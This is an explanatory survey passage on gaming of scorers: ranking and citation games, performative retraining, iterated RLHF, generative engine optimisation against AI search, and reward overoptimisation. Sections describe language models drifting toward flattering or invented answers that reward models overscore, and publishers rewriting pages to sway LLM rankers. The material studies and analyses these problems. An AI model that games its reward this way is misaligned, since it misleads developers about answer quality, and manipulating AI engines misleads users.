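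Theory for language-model scorers is still limited. In *Breaking the Gradient Barrier*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to classify manipulated submissions from examples in its prompt, without retraining it. They prove that the model's internal calculations can simulate both the agents' changes and the evaluator's adjustments, but the proofs assume a linear decision rule. They rely on experiments for non-linear rules.

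### What existence theorems still guarantee

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many choices has a mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which players may choose at random. There are only finitely many texts of a given maximum length, so a ranking game between publishers who write them always has a mixed equilibrium, however complex the neural ranker is.

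The theorem doesn't cover how good the equilibrium is. If a ranker always places pages stuffed with a certain phrase above honest pages, and adding the phrase has no downside for publishers, then every publisher stuffs its page in equilibrium.

It also doesn't imply that publishers will settle down. Suppose two publishers can each choose one of three pages, which score as follows on three queries:

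| Page | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on two queries, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. In the only equilibrium, each publisher picks each of the three pages with probability 1/3. If they instead take turns switching to the best reply to the other's page, they cycle from A to B to C and back to A forever.

Real games of this kind are also far too large to solve by listing every choice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are more than $10^{2349}$ possible pages of 500 tokens. Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games in general, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a scorer that best fits the behavior it causes is also PPAD-complete when agents react strongly enough to changes in the scorer. Such a scorer exists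 under mild assumptions, but the evaluator may have no practical way to find it.

If documents are points in a continuous space instead, a mixed equilibrium still exists when the space is closed and bounded and payoffs change continuously with the documents. Payoffs are not continuous when documents are ranked purely by score, because a tiny edit can move a publisher from second place to first. They are continuous under a softmax ranking, so a mixed equilibrium exists, but publishers who keep making profitable changes may never reach one.

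## What happens when the scorer is retrained on behaviour it provoked?

An evaluator who can't predict how agents will respond can refit the scorer to whatever they submit. Each new spam filter, for example, learns from recent messages, many of which spammers wrote to get past the previous filter. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for this situation, where a deployed model changes the data its successor learns from.

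### Stable and optimal scorers

Let $\theta$ be the scorer's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases that appear once that scorer is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the scorer's loss on a case $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the scorer itself brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

An optimal scorer makes this as small as possible, so it is the scorer an evaluator would choose in a Stackelberg equilibrium. A stable scorer only has to fit its own data best:

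$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

An evaluator who refits a stable scorer gets the same scorer back.

Stable scorers can be much worse than optimal ones. In the pass-mark example, where people at 0 or above are qualified and anyone will add up to 2 points to pass, every mark from 1 to 2 is stable, but only 2 is optimal. Suppose the evaluator starts at 0, finds out afterwards who was qualified, and then picks the mark, in steps of 0.1, that would have made the fewest mistakes on the latest submissions. With the mark at 0, everyone from −2 to 0 ends up at 0. Almost nobody there is qualified, so the evaluator raises the mark to 0.1, and people move up to 0.1 instead. After ten refits the mark reaches 1, the lowest stable mark, and stays there, with the evaluator still misjudging 10% of people.

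The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem for a model that forecasts outcomes it also influences. Such a model can usually find a forecast that comes exactly true, but it can still score arbitrarily badly. For example, a forecast of 50% can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

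$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the scorer changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the scorer moves away from its best fit, and $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Each refit then divides the distance to the stable point by at least $\gamma/(\varepsilon\beta)$. When agents respond only weakly, the stable point also has nearly the lowest possible loss.

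Suppose a school compares applicants with $\theta$, its estimate of the average applicant's score. The average would be 10 without gaming, but applicants inflate their scores to keep up with the standard, which raises the average to $10+\varepsilon\theta$. Each year the school resets $\theta$ to the latest average, which minimizes squared error. With a loss of half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

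| Refits | Estimate when $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Estimate when $\varepsilon=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 321.5 |

With the weaker response, the estimate approaches 20. The school then predicts the average correctly, although half of it is inflation. With the stronger response, the estimate grows forever. (There is a stable point at −50, but retraining moves away from it.)

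The theorem doesn't cover the pass mark, because the number of mistakes jumps as the mark moves. Retraining happened to settle in that case, but Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that it never settles if even a small share of people don't respond to the mark.

Neural networks don't meet the conditions either, since their loss isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on the network's predictions rather than its parameters. This makes sense because agents respond to the scores they get, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores.

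Evaluators also usually retrain on a sample, such as an app's existing users. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a worst case in which people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The model then looks accurate on the sample but is wrong about everyone else. They find that the more a model changes the world, the less the evaluator can learn from it, but that retraining on the distorted sample can improve the guarantees on how well the model generalises.

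### Who leads when the scorer updates quickly?

Suppose spammers revise their messages once a week. If the filter stays in place for months, they have time to find the best way past it, and the evaluator leads as usual. If the filter is retrained every few hours, a new message mostly faces a filter that has already adapted to it, so spammers should choose their messages with that reaction in mind. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under suitable conditions, an evaluator who updates much more slowly than the agents reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the evaluator leads, while one who updates much faster reaches the equilibrium in which the agents lead.

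Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage, then returned once the pricing algorithm had raised fares. Those drivers clearly gained at somebody else's expense, but the researchers also found settings in which both sides are better off when the agents lead.

One of these is linear regression. In a version with a single feature, the original feature $x_0$ averages 0 with a variance of 1, and the outcome is $x_0$ plus noise. Agents add $\mu$ to the feature, up to a limit of 2, and want a high prediction $\theta(x_0+\mu)$. The weight that fits the inflated data best is

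$$\theta=\frac{1}{1+\mu^2}$$

| | Inflation $\mu$ | Weight $\theta$ | Agents' average gain | Evaluator's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the evaluator moves first, agents take the weight as given and inflate up to their limit. When agents move first, they foresee that more inflation will make the evaluator cut the weight, so they stop at 1. If their limit is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

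This example assumes that the evaluator can't subtract a constant from every prediction and that the agents act as a group. If the evaluator could subtract a constant, it would remove the shared inflation, as the statistician does in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, and neither side would care who led. If the agents acted separately, a single spammer among thousands would have almost no effect on the next filter, and so no reason to hold back.

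Zrnic and colleagues also simulated logistic regression with 100 data points. When agents could move 2 units, both sides did better with the agents leading if 10% or 50% of people were qualified. The order made no difference in the long run if 90% were qualified or if agents could move only 1 unit.

### Learning without knowing the costs

An evaluator that only refits to what it sees can end up at a poor stable point. It can do better by experimenting with different rules, even if it doesn't know how hard it is for people to game them. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study an evaluator who publishes linear weights $w_t$ in each round $t$. An agent then arrives with true features and a manipulation cost, but the evaluator sees only the submission $\hat x_t$ and, later, the true label $y_t$. Only unqualified agents, such as spammers,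 change their features.

The evaluator's Stackelberg regret over $n$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} c(\hat x_t(w_t),y_t,w_t)-\min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{n} c(\hat x_t(w),y_t,w)$$

where $c$ is the loss. The regret compares the evaluator with the best fixed rule, using the submissions that agents would have made under that rule. Testing another filter on old messages would be misleading, because spammers would have written different messages to get past it.

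The evaluator can't calculate how its loss would change with the rule, so it estimates this by making small random changes to the rule. Suppose the current weight is 0.5, and the loss after agents respond would be 0.5 at a weight of 0.6 and 0.3 at a weight of 0.4. The evaluator tries one of the two weights at random and divides the loss by 0.1, with a minus sign if it tried the lower weight. The result is either 5 or −3. These average to 1, the slope between the two points, so over many rounds the evaluator moves the right way. But each estimate is far off, so learning is slow.

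Dong and colleagues proved that when a fixed share of agents are strategic, the regret grows no faster than $\sqrt d\,n^{3/4}$ with $d$ features, compared with $\sqrt n$ when none are. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, rather than 4 times as many. The proof assumes that costs grow faster than linearly with distance, as squared distance does, and that agents gain from every increase in their score, with no pass mark.

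Learning can be much harder without such smooth costs. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) represent possible submissions as points in a network, where each agent can move to any neighboring point. In their main example, 100 outer points surround one central point. Each of 100 rules accepts a different outer point and nothing else, and the evaluator knows that one of these rules is perfect.

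If nobody gamed, the evaluator could follow the majority of the remaining rules and make at most 6 mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of those rules. Now suppose agents can game, and a qualified agent arrives at the center. Under any single rule, this agent would move to the accepted outer point and pass. But no outer point has majority support, so the combined rule rejects every point and the agent stays where it is. The evaluator's mistake eliminates no rules, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

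Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by accepting any point that a small share of the remaining rules accept, which guarantees at most about 470 mistakes in this example. They also prove that any evaluator who doesn't randomise can be forced to make at least 99.

Randomising the rule can remove this dependence on the number of neighbours, but only if the evaluator shows agents the rule it has drawn before they respond. If agents respond to the probabilities of the possible rules instead, the dependence remains. One of the randomised algorithms occasionally accepts everybody, so nobody has any reason to move and the evaluator sees people's true features. A bank using this algorithm would have to make some bad loans.

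### Agents who plan ahead

The evaluators above face agents who care only about the current decision. An agent who expects to return may accept a low score now to mislead the evaluator. Suppose a publisher can submit an unusual page that loses it 0.3 today but leads the evaluator to adopt a rule that gives the publisher an extra 0.1 in every later round. If the publisher values each round at 90% of the one before, the future gain is worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.3 it gives up. If the evaluator waits 20 rounds before using what it learned, the gain is worth only about 0.12, and the publisher does better by responding to the current rule.

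Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this idea into a general method. If an agent values each round at $\gamma$ times the previous one, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a delay of

$$D=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

rounds ensures that the agent never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ in the current round. (These symbols are separate from the ones in the retraining condition.) With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 922 when it is 0.99. The evaluator also needs a learning method that tolerates small departures from the best response. For strategic classification, the resulting regret grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so even very patient agents slow learning only moderately.

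Delay doesn't stop gaming. It only makes agents game the current rule in the ordinary way, which the evaluator can learn to anticipate.

Agents' foresight drives both this result and the case for fast updates, though the two seem to conflict. Agents who expect a quick refit may hold back to preserve the weight on a feature, as in the regression example, or they may feed the evaluator misleading data. Fast updates are therefore risky unless the evaluator knows which response will benefit the agents more.

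### Reward models that learn from the models they score

Reward models can go through the same loop. Training moves a language model towards answers that the current reward model scores highly. Developers then collect preferences between the new answers and train the next reward model on those preferences. Unlike a bank or a search engine, the developer controls both the language model and the reward model, including how often each is updated. Standard training also gives the language model credit only for its current reward, so it creates no direct incentive to give up reward now to make the next reward model easier to score well on.

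Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, comparing answers to 1,000 instructions in each round.

In the first round, the judge's scores fell below zero once training moved the language model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at similar distances if each round restarted from the original language model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's remained after the fourth.

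The best reward models learned from the comparisons of all rounds combined. By the fourth round they had four times as much data as in the first round, which must explain part of their advantage. But reward models that used only the newest comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, so fresh answers helped even without more data. Averaging the old and new reward models brought little further benefit at the smaller size.

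Restarting the language model each round mattered a great deal, because a better reward model couldn't undo what the language model had already learned from a worse one. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, and the reward model learned from a sample of old and new comparisons, the average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Developers can also update both models continuously. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) refitted a reward model after every 64 comparisons while training a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of ordinary training on 200,000. It also chose pairs of answers on which the reward model was most uncertain, so frequent updating accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. They project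 a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that extrapolates far beyond their data.

Under earlier methods, performance collapsed after some number of batches of continuous updating. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the usual training signal, which is the reward model's probability that one answer beats another, minus one half. As in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so these gains show better agreement with that model, not necessarily with people.

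Some newer methods update the reward model with less outside help. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses feedback from the language model for frequent, lightweight updates. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a group of new answers, discards the ambiguous ones, sorts the rest into positive and negative examples, and trains on them. This might improve a reward model whose judgments are already mostly right. But if it wrongly gives long answers higher scores, it will sort them into the positive examples, and training will reinforce the error. Its scores could become stable while still being wrong, and only labels from outside the loop would reveal the error.

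## What happens when publishers optimise for AI-generated answers?

An AI search engine such as ChatGPT or Perplexity turns a question into search queries and retrieves some web pages. A language model then uses those pages to write an answer, citing a few of them as sources. Publishers who used to compete for the top of a list of search results now compete for these citations. They can lose at either step, because the search may not find their page or the model may cite other pages instead.

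### How AI search picks its sources

For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) spent 90 days collecting 158,099 answers to commercial questions, most of them about home internet in the United States. On those questions, ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and Gemini cited ten, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

They then repeated the questions in a way that showed what each engine searched for and found. Every page ChatGPT cited came from its own search. Whether that search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the pages' own properties explained only 2.8%. The engines write new queries for every answer, and their search results rarely match those of Google or Bing.

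Publishers face a scorer that is opaque and unstable. When Chen and Koudas compared two-week periods ten weeks apart, only 14% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations across a website's pages was common to both. Publishers also can't change some of the outcome by editing their pages. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand, it had no supporting page and apparently relied on its training.

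### What publishers change

Generative engine optimisation means changing web content so that it appears in AI answers. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) summarises the tactics in the original 2024 work, which include a more authoritative tone, added citations and smoother prose. Later researchers appended optimised text to product descriptions to make a model recommend the products. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes commercial agencies that also work on where content appears, writing ranked lists of recommended products and posting them on platforms that AI engines read. Several operators of AI assistants, a group that includes Baidu and ByteDance, also run such platforms.

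Much of the standard advice seems to be wrong. Consultants often tell publishers to add a block of frequently asked questions, and pages with one get 18% more citations. But Chen and Koudas found that this advantage disappears when they compare pages of the same website. Popular websites use these blocks more, and engines cite popular websites more for other reasons. Pages still had an advantage when their text better matched the questions people ask. A page whose best paragraph matched better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations. This could be improvement or gaming, since a publisher can get a better match by answering the question or just by repeating its wording.

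Rewriting pages to suit the model has also done poorly in controlled tests. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested tactics on products, news, debates and other subjects, and measured how much earlier the model cited the rewritten page. With GPT-4o mini as the engine, only 3 of 54 combinations of tactic and subject gave a significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. The best tactic for retail products, adding a summary at the top of the page, moved a page up by 0.36 places on average. Putting the same page first among the sources the model reads moved it up by 2.77 places.

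The 2024 work reported much larger gains, but it measured them mainly by how many words of the answer drew on a page. A model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier.

### A game in which the answer moves

In the ranking games described earlier, publishers compete to be closest to a fixed target. In AI search, the target is partly their own work, because the engine writes its answer from their pages. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this by adapting the game of Madmon and colleagues. A publisher's payoff is now its share of the citations, minus $\lambda$ times the squared distance between its current and original documents. Documents closer to the answer get more citations, and the answer is the point

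$$y=\alpha\cdot\frac1k\sum_{j\in S_k}x_j+(1-\alpha)\,z$$

The engine averages the $k$ documents closest to the question and mixes the result with $z$, its own estimate of the answer. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the documents count. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $z$ is the question itself, the game is the same as the earlier one with a fixed target.

Language models are too complicated for proofs of this kind, so Dekel and colleagues replace the model with this average, which leaves out a lot. If one page says a drug is safe and another says it is dangerous, the average lies halfway between them, whereas a language model might side with one page or report the disagreement. The game also lets a publisher outside the chosen $k$ earn citations, although ChatGPT cited only pages its search had found.

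### Winner-takes-all citation

Suppose the document closest to the answer gets all the citations. Three publishers each have an original document at 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1, and the answer is the plain average of their current documents, which are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The answer is at 0.6, so the second publisher gets all the citations.

The first publisher now moves to 0.65, halfway between its rivals. The answer moves to 0.65 too, so the publisher gets every citation for a penalty of about 0.02. The second then moves to 0.675, halfway between the other two, and the third moves to 0.6625. The edits keep shrinking, but each one wins every citation, so they can go on forever.

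This game does have equilibria. If all three publish the same document, each gets a third of the citations. A publisher that moves away alone moves the answer only a third as far, so its rivals end up closer to it and take all the citations. This is true wherever the shared document lies between 0 and 1, so all three could settle on a page that has little to do with the question, though a real engine would presumably then look for other sources.

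When the original documents are far apart, there may be no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose one of five publishers has an original document at 1 and the other four have theirs at 0. If they all publish the same document, each gets a fifth of the citations, which justifies moving at most about 0.45, since 0.45 squared is about 0.2. No point is that close to both 0 and 1, so at least one publisher would do better by not moving that far. If the documents differ, some publisher can always gain by moving. Dekel and colleagues proved that there is no pure equilibrium in a class of such games, and in some where the engine reads only part of the documents.

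### Softer ways of sharing citations

The softmax function gives every document a share, with the largest going to the closest document. Dekel and colleagues proved that this produces a potential game only if every publisher gets the same share whatever it writes. The lack of a potential doesn't prove that publishers will cycle, but the researchers also constructed cases in which publishers can cycle if $\beta$, which sets how strongly softmax favours the closest document, is high enough.

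In one such case, the three original documents are at 1, 0 and 0, $\lambda$ is 1, and the answer is again the plain average. The first publisher starts at 0.4 and the other two at 0. The second never moves. With $\beta$ at 20, the other two can repeat these four moves forever:

| Who moves | From | To | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First publisher | 0.4 | 1 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
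| Third publisher | 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| First publisher | 1 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Third publisher | 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

As with ranked lists, publishers are guaranteed to settle eventually only under the linear function, which compares each document's distance from the answer with the average of the others. The guarantee holds if the answer uses every publisher's document, because the result is then a potential game. It no longer holds if the engine leaves out even one document, and Dekel and colleagues give an example in which three publishers go through an eight-step cycle when the engine reads only two documents. Web search always leaves documents out, so the guarantee fits small, closed collections much better. As before, the linear function also limits even the best document to a small share when there are many publishers.

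The equilibrium it guarantees may not help users much either. Suppose three publishers have original documents at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, $\lambda$ is 0.5, the linear function is as steep as it can be, and the engine only averages the documents. The publishers end up at 0.275, 0.5 and 0.725. Their documents become more alike, and two of the publishers incur a penalty for changing theirs, but the answer is still at 0.5, the same as if nobody had changed anything.

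### Stability can make users worse off

Dekel and colleagues also simulated five publishers with random original documents, 500 times for each setting. Under winner-takes-all citation, almost no run settled. All the softmax and linear runs settled when the engine used every document, but some didn't when it used fewer.

The softmax result offers limited reassurance. The cycles in the proofs occur only when softmax is much closer to winner-takes-all than it was in the simulations. The main simulations set $\beta$ to 1, where even the most distant document gets more than a third of the weight of a perfect one, and further tests used values no higher than 2.

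The simulations measured what publishers earn, how relevant the answer is to the question, and how relevant the cited pages are to the answer.

| Change | Publishers' total payoff | Answer's relevance | Citations' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all instead of softmax or linear | Much lower | Higher in most settings | Higher |
| Engine uses more of the documents (softmax or linear) | Higher | Lower, except when going from one to two | Higher |
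| Documents count for more against the engine's own idea of the answer (softmax or linear) | Higher | Lower | Higher |

Winner-takes-all citation is the least stable rule, so publishers have to keep rewriting their pages. It is often the best rule for users, though, because publishers must stay very close to the answer to be cited at all. The exception was when the answer came entirely from the publishers' documents and used all of them. In that case, winner-takes-all gave less relevant answers than the other rules. Using more documents makes the game more stable but brings in pages further from the question. An operator who cares mainly about users might accept endless rewriting, while one who needs publishers to stay in business might prefer softmax.

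### Twenty rounds with a language-model ranker

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a real language model as the scorer. The researchers took 20 queries from each of six domains (retail, video games, books, web questions, news and debates), with 5 to 10 documents per query. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked each query's documents five times, seeing them in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the results. They then fitted a simple statistical model to 25 features, such as length, headings and density of citations, to find the five that best separated the top 10% of documents from the rest.

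In each round, GPT-5.4 mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring them closer to the winners' average on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. The process ran for 20 rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the documents' quality every five rounds.

The ranking was a reasonable stand-in for citation. When the same model wrote answers from the documents, a cited document had ranked above an uncited one about 85% of the time.

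The main result is that, in all six domains, a document's closeness to the winning profile was less correlated with the judge's rating of its quality after 20 rounds. The correlation fell by 0.068 on average, from about 0.12, with drops of 0.018 for books and 0.107 for web questions. Closeness to the profile, already a weak indicator of quality, became a weaker one. Quality itself hardly changed in several domains and rose slightly for retail. The documents for each query didn't become much more alike.

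To check that rewriting alone wasn't responsible, Gao and colleagues ran a control in which documents moved towards randomly chosen features.

| Domain | Change in correlation, winners' features | Change in correlation, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debates | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This only weakly supports the idea that chasing the ranking causes the drift. In the debate domain, the control runs began with a correlation of only 0.009, compared with 0.104 in the main runs, so there was almost no correlation to lose. The correlation also varied a lot between rounds. For news, it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, which was higher than at the start, and 0.060 after 20. In a second control, the similarity between documents stayed the same, but nobody had rewritten anything, so little change was possible.

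CHASE can't show whether equilibria like those of Dekel and colleagues arise in practice, because its publishers don't plan ahead, don't consider what their rivals will do, and keep a rewritten document even if it ranks lower than the old one. A publisher following better-response dynamics would undo such a change.

### When rivals use the same tactics

Tactics that work for one publisher become less useful as others adopt them. Puerto and colleagues applied their two best tactics to between one and ten of the documents competing for a query, and the average gain shrank towards zero as more documents used them. This is unavoidable because the ten documents share ten places, so one can move up only if another moves down.

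Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a small language model to read the rival pages and choose any combination of 15 tactics, such as adding statistics, shortening the text or listing pros and cons. To create training examples, the researchers tried up to 50 combinations on a page and measured the page's visibility in the answer with each. They then trained the model to prefer the best combination to a similar one that did clearly worse.

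The visibility score depends on how much of the answer cites a page and how early those citations appear. With five pages per question, an average page scores about 20. The second column averages results across cases where zero to four of the other pages had been optimised.

| Target page | No rivals optimised | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Best earlier method | 28.0 | 25.2 |
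| Chosen after reading rivals | 32.6 | 29.9 |

A publisher that does nothing loses visibility as others optimise. When all four rivals had optimised, pages that used a single tactic scored lower than an untouched page does when nobody optimises. The new method lost 11.4% of its visibility as the number of optimised rivals rose from zero to four, the smallest decline of any method.

But the rivals in this test rewrote their pages only once. If all five publishers used the new method, they couldn't all score 30, and their average would return to about 20. They would have done the extra work for no average gain, as happens when every agent inflates a public score. Still, no publisher could safely stop alone, because an untouched page does worse than average.

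Readers may also be worse off. The score for faithfulness to the source fell from 8.3 for answers based on the original pages to 4.9 for answers based on pages rewritten with the new method, though coverage of key points rose from 6.6 to 7.5. Sourirajan and colleagues argue that the faithfulness score also penalises correct information that the rewriting added. That is possible, but they didn't measure how much of the added information was correct.

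### Rewarding facts that the engine can check

An engine could try to detect optimised pages and cite them less, but this risks punishing honest publishers. *GEO-Flag* (2026) tested detectors on optimised and ordinary pages. For one detector that relied on word frequencies, the false-alarm rate on unoptimised pages differed by 56 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, show why an engine may stop using penalties. In their model, publishers see the engine's current defence and rewrite their pages, then the engine compares the old and new versions and adjusts. If good pages tend to share clear headings and summaries with manipulative ones, a penalty on those features affects both. The engine's best penalty gets weaker as the overlap grows, and beyond a certain point it is zero.

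They propose to add a reward, so that a page's chance of citation depends on

$$a\cdot\text{quality}-b\cdot\text{manipulation}+c\cdot\text{verifiable facts}$$

A language model counts the facts that the new version of a page presents more prominently and that the old version supports. For a pair of earphones, these might be the battery life, weight and sweat resistance. Calling them "expert-recommended" earns no credit if the old page doesn't support it. The engine subtracts the credit, up to a limit, from a suspicion score based on the rewriting patterns it has observed. It then places the less suspicious pages earlier among the sources the model reads, without removing any.

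Xu and colleagues tested this over five rounds with three datasets and three answer engines. Let $g_0$ be the visibility of the original pages, $g_a$ that of the rewritten pages without a defence, and $g_d$ that of the rewritten pages with one. Their main measure adds the share of visibility that the defence takes away to the publishers' gain over their original visibility:

$$\text{Net}=\frac{g_a-g_d}{g_a}+\frac{g_d-g_0}{g_0}=g_d\left(\frac1{g_0}-\frac1{g_a}\right)$$

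The reward had the highest Net in all nine settings, with an average lead of 12.1 percentage points over the next best defence. But Net is a poor way to judge a defence. The right-hand side shows that whenever rewriting raises visibility, Net is higher the less the defence takes away. For shopping questions with Gemini, the reward's Net was 16.6 points. The published figures imply that with no defence, the same rewritten pages would have gained about 19% in visibility, giving a Net of about 19.

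The same calculation shows almost no gain from rewriting under the other defences, so the reward's lead comes mostly from publishers writing pages that engines are more likely to cite. Engines may well have cited these pages more because they were better. A language model rated them 0.76 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 under the other defences, and also rated the final answers slightly higher.

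The reward also seems to work when publishers know the rule. When Xu and colleagues told the simulated publisher the rule and let it optimise its pages against that rule, Net fell but stayed well above the level achieved by simply warning the model. Letting publishers supply outside evidence worked badly, because they could create a second page to support their own fabrications, and the engine then missed many of them.

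If a revised page is checked only against the old version, a false claim that was already there can earn credit, so a publisher who plans ahead could put one in the first version and make it more prominent in the second. A publisher who runs a new laboratory test and adds the result earns no credit for it, because the old page doesn't contain it.

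## What happens when a model is trained to maximise a learned reward?

Developers who train a language model against a reward model often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model may be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

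Here $U$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The drift $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, measured in nats. It is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the answers $y$ that the trained model writes.

This has the same form as an agent's payoff, value minus cost. The best response multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer 1% of the time and a plain one otherwise, and the flattering answer scores 2 points higher. In the best response, the flattering answer's probability rises to about 36% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 97% when $\beta$ is 0.25.

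But the drift penalty is a poor substitute for a manipulation cost. A family that buys books has less money afterwards, whereas a language model loses nothing by changing its answers. The developer can weaken the penalty or leave it out. The penalty also measures how unusual an answer is, which is a poor guide to how hard it would be to earn the score honestly. An invented statistic and a correct one get the same penalty if the starting model was equally likely to write them.

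### What selection does on its own

Developers can also use a reward model without any training, by having the language model write $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-$n$ sampling, shows what happens when a score is right on average but noisy.

Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 100 answers averages about 3.5.

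When quality and error have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more to a high score, so quality accounts for only half of it. If the error has four times the variance of quality, it behaves like the sum of four independent errors, each as variable as quality. Quality is then one of five interchangeable parts of the score, so it accounts for a fifth.

| Variance of error | Average score of the best of 100 | Average quality of that answer |
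|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The noisiest scorer gives the highest score to the worst choice. Choosing from more answers still improves quality in this model, though quality rises more slowly than the score. With equal variances, the best of 10,000 answers has an average score of 5.4 and an average quality of 2.7, up from 1.8.

### When a few errors are enormous

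That conclusion depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward from them. It drifts by only about 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of its answers are the same as before. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 answers for the same gain. The drift then falls to 0.00015 nats, so the penalty does little to discourage very strange answers that are very rare.

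If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, both strategies would cost about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little drift, while their quality is no better than the starting model's. Selecting answers by score has the same problem if quality has a much lighter tail than the error. As the cutoff score rises, the average quality of the answers kept falls back to the average for all answers. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty on drift raises average quality, without limit if quality has no upper bound.

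To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked light-tailed on most tests, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a drift of 13 nats.

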